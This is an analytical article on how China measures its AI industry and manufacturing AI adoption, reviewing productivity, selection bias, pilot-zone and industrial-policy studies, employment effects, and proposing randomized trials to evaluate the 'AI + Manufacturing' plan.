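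China's "core AI industry" has passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and includes more than 6,600 companies, an MIIT official said on 2 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The minister, Li Lecheng, had already given the same total in March as the value for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). MIIT estimates the industry's value for the first half of 2026 at more than 750 billion yuan, as reported in CCTV News' *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026).

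CAICT divides the industry into three layers. TechNode (2025) gives each layer's revenue for 2024, and China Daily (2026) gives each layer's growth in 2025. Applying the growth rates to the 2024 revenue gives a rough breakdown for 2025.

| Layer | Revenue in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Implied revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, such as chips and computing | 309.9 billion yuan | 59% | About 493 billion yuan |
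| Models and frameworks | 31.5 billion yuan | 189% | About 91 billion yuan |
| Applications | 566.5 billion yuan | 22% | About 691 billion yuan |
| Total | 907.9 billion yuan | 40% | About 1,275 billion yuan |

Models make up only 7% of the total, while applications make up more than half. TechNode reports that AI phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth in applications in 2024. Chinese companies shipped over 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026. At an assumed 3,000 yuan each, those would be worth 300 billion yuan, or 40% of MIIT's estimate for the whole industry in that period. CAICT may count only part of a phone's price, but the total depends heavily on how much is counted.

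Adding up revenue can also count the same product twice. If a chip company sells an accelerator for 100 yuan and another company sells it inside a server for 150, their combined revenue is 250 yuan, even though the finished server is worth only 150. The total therefore doesn't show the industry's share of China's economy.

Local figures are hard to reconcile with the national one. *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) puts the city's AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, or half the national total, but that is only 39% of CAICT's total for that year. *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) estimates Shanghai's at over 550 billion yuan in 2025. Even if Beijing's industry didn't grow in 2025, the two cities would account for about 70% of the national total, leaving 30% for everyone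 else, including Huawei and Tencent in Guangdong and Alibaba in Zhejiang. The cities probably use broader definitions than CAICT does.

CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one that defines the AI sector and one for deciding which companies belong to it. If MIIT adopts them before it reports on 2027, the reported total could rise or fall without any change in the industry. A fair report would also recalculate the earlier years using the new standards.

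### Comparison with the United States

The US government doesn't publish a total for a "core AI industry", so US and Chinese revenue can't be compared on the same definition. The closest substitute is CAICT's worldwide count of AI companies, which gives a five-person start-up the same weight as Huawei. In early 2024 CAICT counted nearly 30,000 companies, of which 34% (roughly 10,000) were American and 15% (roughly 4,500) were Chinese. China's share was still 15% in June 2026.

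Nvidia's revenue is a rough lower limit for American revenue. It was more than $200 billion in the year to January 2026, about nine-tenths of it from data centres. That is nearly three times the roughly $71 billion for China's entire foundation layer in the table above.

China's share of the world market depends almost entirely on which estimate of that market is used. CCID, another research institute linked to MIIT, cites an estimate of $757.6 billion for 2025, while a white paper from Japan's communications ministry cites one of $244.2 billion. China's $174 billion is 23% of the first estimate and 71% of the second. The 71% figure is far too high given Nvidia's sales, because it combines a broad Chinese definition with a narrow global one. China is very likely second to the United States on any consistent definition, but no published figures show how far behind it is.

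### Selling AI and using it

Chinese electronics manufacturers increased their value added by 15.8% in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 5.3% for industry as a whole, China Daily reports. The article gives the gap as 10.3 percentage points, but its figures differ by 10.5. The manufacturers' profits more than doubled in the first eight months, to 847.5 billion yuan, and the increase accounted for 62% of the profit growth of all larger industrial companies. MIIT's spokesperson named AI as the main driver.

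This is strong evidence of demand for AI hardware. If electronics makes up a tenth of industrial value added, the rest of industry grew by about 4.1%. CCTV reports that China's statistics bureau likewise attributes more than a third of industrial growth to makers of digital products.

A boom in orders doesn't make a factory more productive. Suppose a company builds 1,000 servers a month with 100 workers. Orders double, so it opens a second identical workshop and hires another 100 people. Its output has doubled, but its output per worker hasn't changed, and it may not use any AI itself. A steelworks that uses a converter model to cut its fuel use by 2% has become more productive, but the gain hardly shows up in the growth figures if it makes the same amount of steel as last year.

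Economists usually measure productivity in one of two ways. Labour productivity is value added per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output left unexplained after accounting for labour, equipment and other inputs. If output rises by 10% while a suitably weighted average of the inputs rises by 8%, TFP has risen by about 2%. Even TFP can mislead during a boom, when factories run machines that used to stand idle at night and output rises without any improvement in technology.

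Results from individual machines don't show the effect on a whole factory's productivity either. CAICT describes an appliance maker that used AI to adjust 85 moulding machines and raised their overall effectiveness by 30%. That would cut the machine cost of each part by 23%. If those machines account for a tenth of the factory's costs, total costs would fall by 2.3%, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

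### How many manufacturers use AI

MIIT's main adoption figure is that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI. Li gave this figure in March, for the end of 2025. China had already reached that level when the eight bodies finished writing the plan. But in December 2026 Xinhua said adoption had exceeded 30% since the "AI + Manufacturing" campaign began, which makes the figure sound like a result of the plan. The statistics bureau said in October that adoption was "steadily" rising, but gave no number.

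In a survey by the research firm IDC, 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies used large models or agents in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier. This is higher than MIIT's rate for AI use overall, even though large models and agents are only part of AI. IDC most likely surveyed bigger or more digital companies, or counted trials that MIIT left out.

American data show how much the definition matters, even within a single survey. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories. Respondents, mostly plant managers, reported on AI in six activities, such as quality control and maintenance, and on particular technologies, such as machine vision.

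| Sample | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan, end of 2025 (MIIT) | "AI technologies", not defined in the announcement | Over 30% |
| Chinese industrial companies, 2025 (IDC) | Large models or agents | 47.5% |
| US factories, 2021 | Any AI, in an activity or as a technology | 22.8% |
| The same US factories | Only the listed AI technologies | 13% |
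| The same US factories | Any AI, weighted by how much of the work relies on it | About 8% |

Nearly 65% of the American factories also used predictive analytics, meaning statistical forecasts that don't learn by themselves. The researchers deliberately kept this separate from AI. If they had let managers count it as AI, the reported rate of AI use could have been almost three times as high.

If large companies use AI more than small ones, the adoption rate also depends on whether it counts companies or workers. Suppose one company in ten is large, and 70% of large companies use AI but only 10% of small ones do. Then 16% of companies use AI. If the large companies employ 60% of all workers, 46% of workers are in companies that use it. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as the adoption rate.

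China's 30% in 2025 and America's 23% in 2021 don't show which country's factories are ahead. MIIT could make its figure more useful by publishing the question it asked and adding the share of production that relies on AI. Otherwise, a factory testing a single AI camera may count the same as one that runs on AI throughout, and nearly half of the AI uses CAICT has tracked are still on trial.

### Why better factories adopt first

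Comparing factories that use AI with those that don't gives a misleading estimate of AI's effect because well-run factories are more likely to adopt AI, a problem economists call selection.

Comparing factories that use AI with those that don't can overstate AI's effect on productivity if well-run factories are more likely to adopt it. In a hypothetical group of 200 factories where AI has no effect, 100 are well run and have a productivity of 120, and the other 100 have a productivity of 100. If 60 of the well-run factories and 20 of the others adopt AI, the adopters average 115 and the rest about 107, an 8% difference that AI did not cause.

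Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that deeper adoption isn't consistently associated with higher revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive, in which case the comparison would understate any benefit from adopting it.

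### American factories: early losses and later gains

The most detailed study of AI in factories, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), links the same Census survey to production records. The researchers found that productivity first fell and later grew faster among early adopters, a pattern they call a J-curve. They tried three methods to address the selection problem.

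The simplest method was to compare factories that were alike in as many other ways as possible. With few controls, factories that used more AI had higher value added, but this apparent benefit came from the kind of factory that adopts AI. It shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for size and industry. After they also accounted for management practices, workers' education and equipment, a factory one standard deviation higher on their AI index had 1.33% lower TFP.

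Controls can't account for unmeasured differences, so the researchers also used an instrument, which is something that affects AI use but has no other connection with productivity. Their instrument was whether managers named a shortage of AI expertise as a barrier. Factories whose managers didn't name this barrier used about 8% more AI. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered TFP by about 44%.

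The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The instrumental-variable method divides the productivity gap between factories with and without AI expertise by the gap in their AI use. If the 8% gap in AI use corresponds to 0.08 standard deviations, a productivity gap of less than 5% is enough to produce the estimate, and any unrelated productivity difference between the two groups would be magnified about twelvefold. The researchers point out that most managers took their jobs before AI skills mattered in hiring, and they control for education and management. They also warn that the estimate applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, not to advanced ones that would have adopted it anyway.

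The third method compared each of about 55,000 companies with its own past, using data from 2012 to 2017. This removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a good location, but not the effect of a change that happened at the same time as adoption, such as a new manager.

There is direct evidence that disruption contributed to the losses. Factories that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as routine reviews of production problems. A Chinese steelworks that replaces its experienced workers' daily meeting with a dashboard could have the same problem.

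The gains came later. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the losses because it covers only factories that survived. For example, if 80 of 100 adopters gained 5% and the other 20 lost 30% and closed, the survivors would show an average gain of 5%, even though the full group lost an average of 2%. An earlier Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* called the evidence for the J-curve causal, but it is safer to rely on the December 2025 version, which says the instrument isn't meant to give "definitive" causal estimates.

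The data also end in 2022, before factories had language models or agents. Newer AI may be easier to install, as office assistants certainly are, but when a system changes how a production line runs, everyone around it still has to adjust.

### Chinese companies and pilot zones

Studies of Chinese companies tend to find gains, some of them implausibly large. In *AI-Driven Productivity Gains* (2023), Gao and Feng report from data on manufacturers that each 1% increase in "AI penetration" raises TFP by 14.2%. If that were literally true, a 5% increase would nearly double a factory's productivity. Their index may well measure something real about modern companies, but the result can't be used to forecast how much a factory would gain from buying an inspection system.

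*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) found that AI capability raised productivity at listed Chinese companies more in technical fields where AI was already well integrated. It measured each company's capability from its strategy statements, hiring and AI assets, and used patents to judge how far each field had integrated AI. The finding fits what happened at the steelworks, where sensors and process models existed long before large models.

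To deal with selection, they used local AI policies as an instrument, reasoning that a city's policy pushes companies towards AI whether or not they are well run. But such policies often bring subsidies, cheap computing and new suppliers too, which could raise productivity by themselves. Strategy statements are also an imperfect measure, because a company can mention AI in its annual report to please investors or officials.

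Other Chinese economists have studied the pilot zones, cities that the government chose to lead in developing and using AI. They usually compare the change among companies inside a zone with the change among companies outside it:

effect of the zone = change inside − change outside

Studies of the zones commonly report that they helped. If average productivity rises from 100 to 112 among companies inside the zones and from 100 to 107 among those outside, the estimated effect is 5 points. This method is sound only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful here because MIIT's 18 zones include Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which already had most of the country's best AI companies. If productivity in such cities was growing faster by one point a year before the zones existed, four years of that trend would account for 4 of the 5 points.

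The science ministry has its own set of AI zones, and several cities are in both programmes. A company in Hangzhou may have benefited from either programme, from Alibaba's presence, or from none of these. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that cities with AI zones did well than that the zone designation caused it.

### Did Made in China 2025 raise productivity?

The "AI + Manufacturing" plan uses many of the same tools as Made in China 2025, including subsidies and official model companies, so the older programme's record is relevant. For *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Branstetter and Li searched listed companies' annual reports for signs that the programme had targeted them, and matched these with the subsidies each company received. The targeted companies seem to have received more money for innovation, but the researchers found little statistical evidence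 that their productivity, research spending, patents or profits rose as a result.

*Picking Winners?* (2022), a companion study with Ren, covered subsidies to listed companies from 2007 to 2018. It found that subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly. This selection of weaker companies makes the policy look worse than it is, since a struggling company might have declined further without help. Subsidies were associated with higher employment in the same year, which may have been what some local officials wanted.

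The main objection to these studies is that they cover only the programme's first years and only listed companies. China already made more electric cars and battery cells than any other country by 2018, but most of the growth in its output and exports came later, so a test that ended in 2018 would have missed it. Subsidies can also help in the right conditions. Aghion and colleagues found in *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015) that Chinese support raised productivity growth more when it went to competitive industries or was spread across many companies.

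But success in a few industries doesn't show that the money was well spent overall. In a 2025 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao estimated that China's industrial policy cost about 4% of GDP a year and lowered the country's TFP by about 1.2%, by drawing capital and workers into favoured companies that used them less well. The TFP result depends on the assumptions of their economic model, but it does explain how a policy can build world-leading industries and still leave the country somewhat less productive. The safest lesson for the AI plan is that a long list of subsidised projects shouldn't count as evidence of higher productivity.

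### Jobs and wages

The plan sets no target for employment or wages. Most of the evidence on automation in Chinese factories concerns robots, which have been in use long enough to study.

Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed Chinese households in *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022). They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, which avoids comparing companies that chose robots with companies that didn't. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 7.5% and hourly earnings by 9%. The losses fell mostly on less educated workers, and those who kept their jobs worked longer hours.

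By contrast, studies of individual companies often find that those adopting robots employ more people. Li, Wang and Bao (2021) found in Chinese customs records that companies that imported robots took on more workers, mainly because they produced more. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%.

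Both sets of results can be right. Suppose two rival factories in a town each employ 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. A study of adopters alone finds 10 new jobs. A study that compares the adopter with its rival finds a benefit of 30 jobs, because it subtracts the rival's loss of 20 from the adopter's gain of 10. The town as a whole has lost 10 jobs. Local officials who collect reports only from model factories will count the 10 new jobs but not the 20 lost at the rival.

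The American AI data show a similar split over time. McElheran and colleagues found that factories shed workers soon after adopting AI. Over four years, though, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. The survey didn't follow individual workers, so the people hired later may not be the ones who lost their jobs.

Wages can also diverge within one country. Humlum estimated that industrial robots in Denmark raised average real wages by about 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by more than 5%. AI may affect wages differently because it also does some of the work of planners, inspectors and engineers. No study has yet tracked wages in Chinese factories long enough after they introduced AI agents to show who gains.

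### How to test the plan

Officials could test part of the plan properly while they carry it out. Pilot bases are a good place to start because they can't serve every manufacturer at once. A base could invite manufacturers to apply for a free trial of an AI system under realistic conditions, screen out unsuitable applicants, and choose among the rest by lottery. The winners and losers would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody can measure.

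Chinese companies have taken part in experiments like this before. Cai and Szeidl randomly assigned some of 2,820 young companies to monthly meetings between managers, and reported in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (2018) that the meetings raised revenue by 8.1%.

The number of companies needed depends on how much their results vary. A common rule for a reliable test is:

companies in each group = 16 × (spread of results ÷ effect to detect)²

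If productivity growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the trial raises it by 5, each group needs 576 companies. Ten industrial bases would have to recruit about 115 applicants each to fill both groups. If only half of the winners used their trial, the average effect would halve and the test would need four times as many companies. It would need far fewer with a steadier measure, such as scrap or energy per tonne. If the standard deviation were 10 points, 64 companies in each group would be enough.

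The researchers should compare all the companies that won places in the lottery with all those that lost, including winners that never used the base and companies that later closed. They should take output and employment figures from tax records, because companies have reason to overstate the programme's benefits in their own reports. They should also choose at random which cities get many places and which get few. Comparing whole cities would show whether the winners merely took orders and workers from neighbouring companies.

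If officials won't accept a lottery, they could score the applicants and let researchers compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. These companies should be nearly the same, provided nobody adjusts the scores to help a favourite. Simply comparing companies before and after they get access would be the weakest option, and would at least need several years of earlier data to show whether the chosen companies were already improving faster than others.

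Any of these tests should run until about 2030, because if Chinese factories follow the American pattern, data collected at the end of 2027 would mostly show the early losses.
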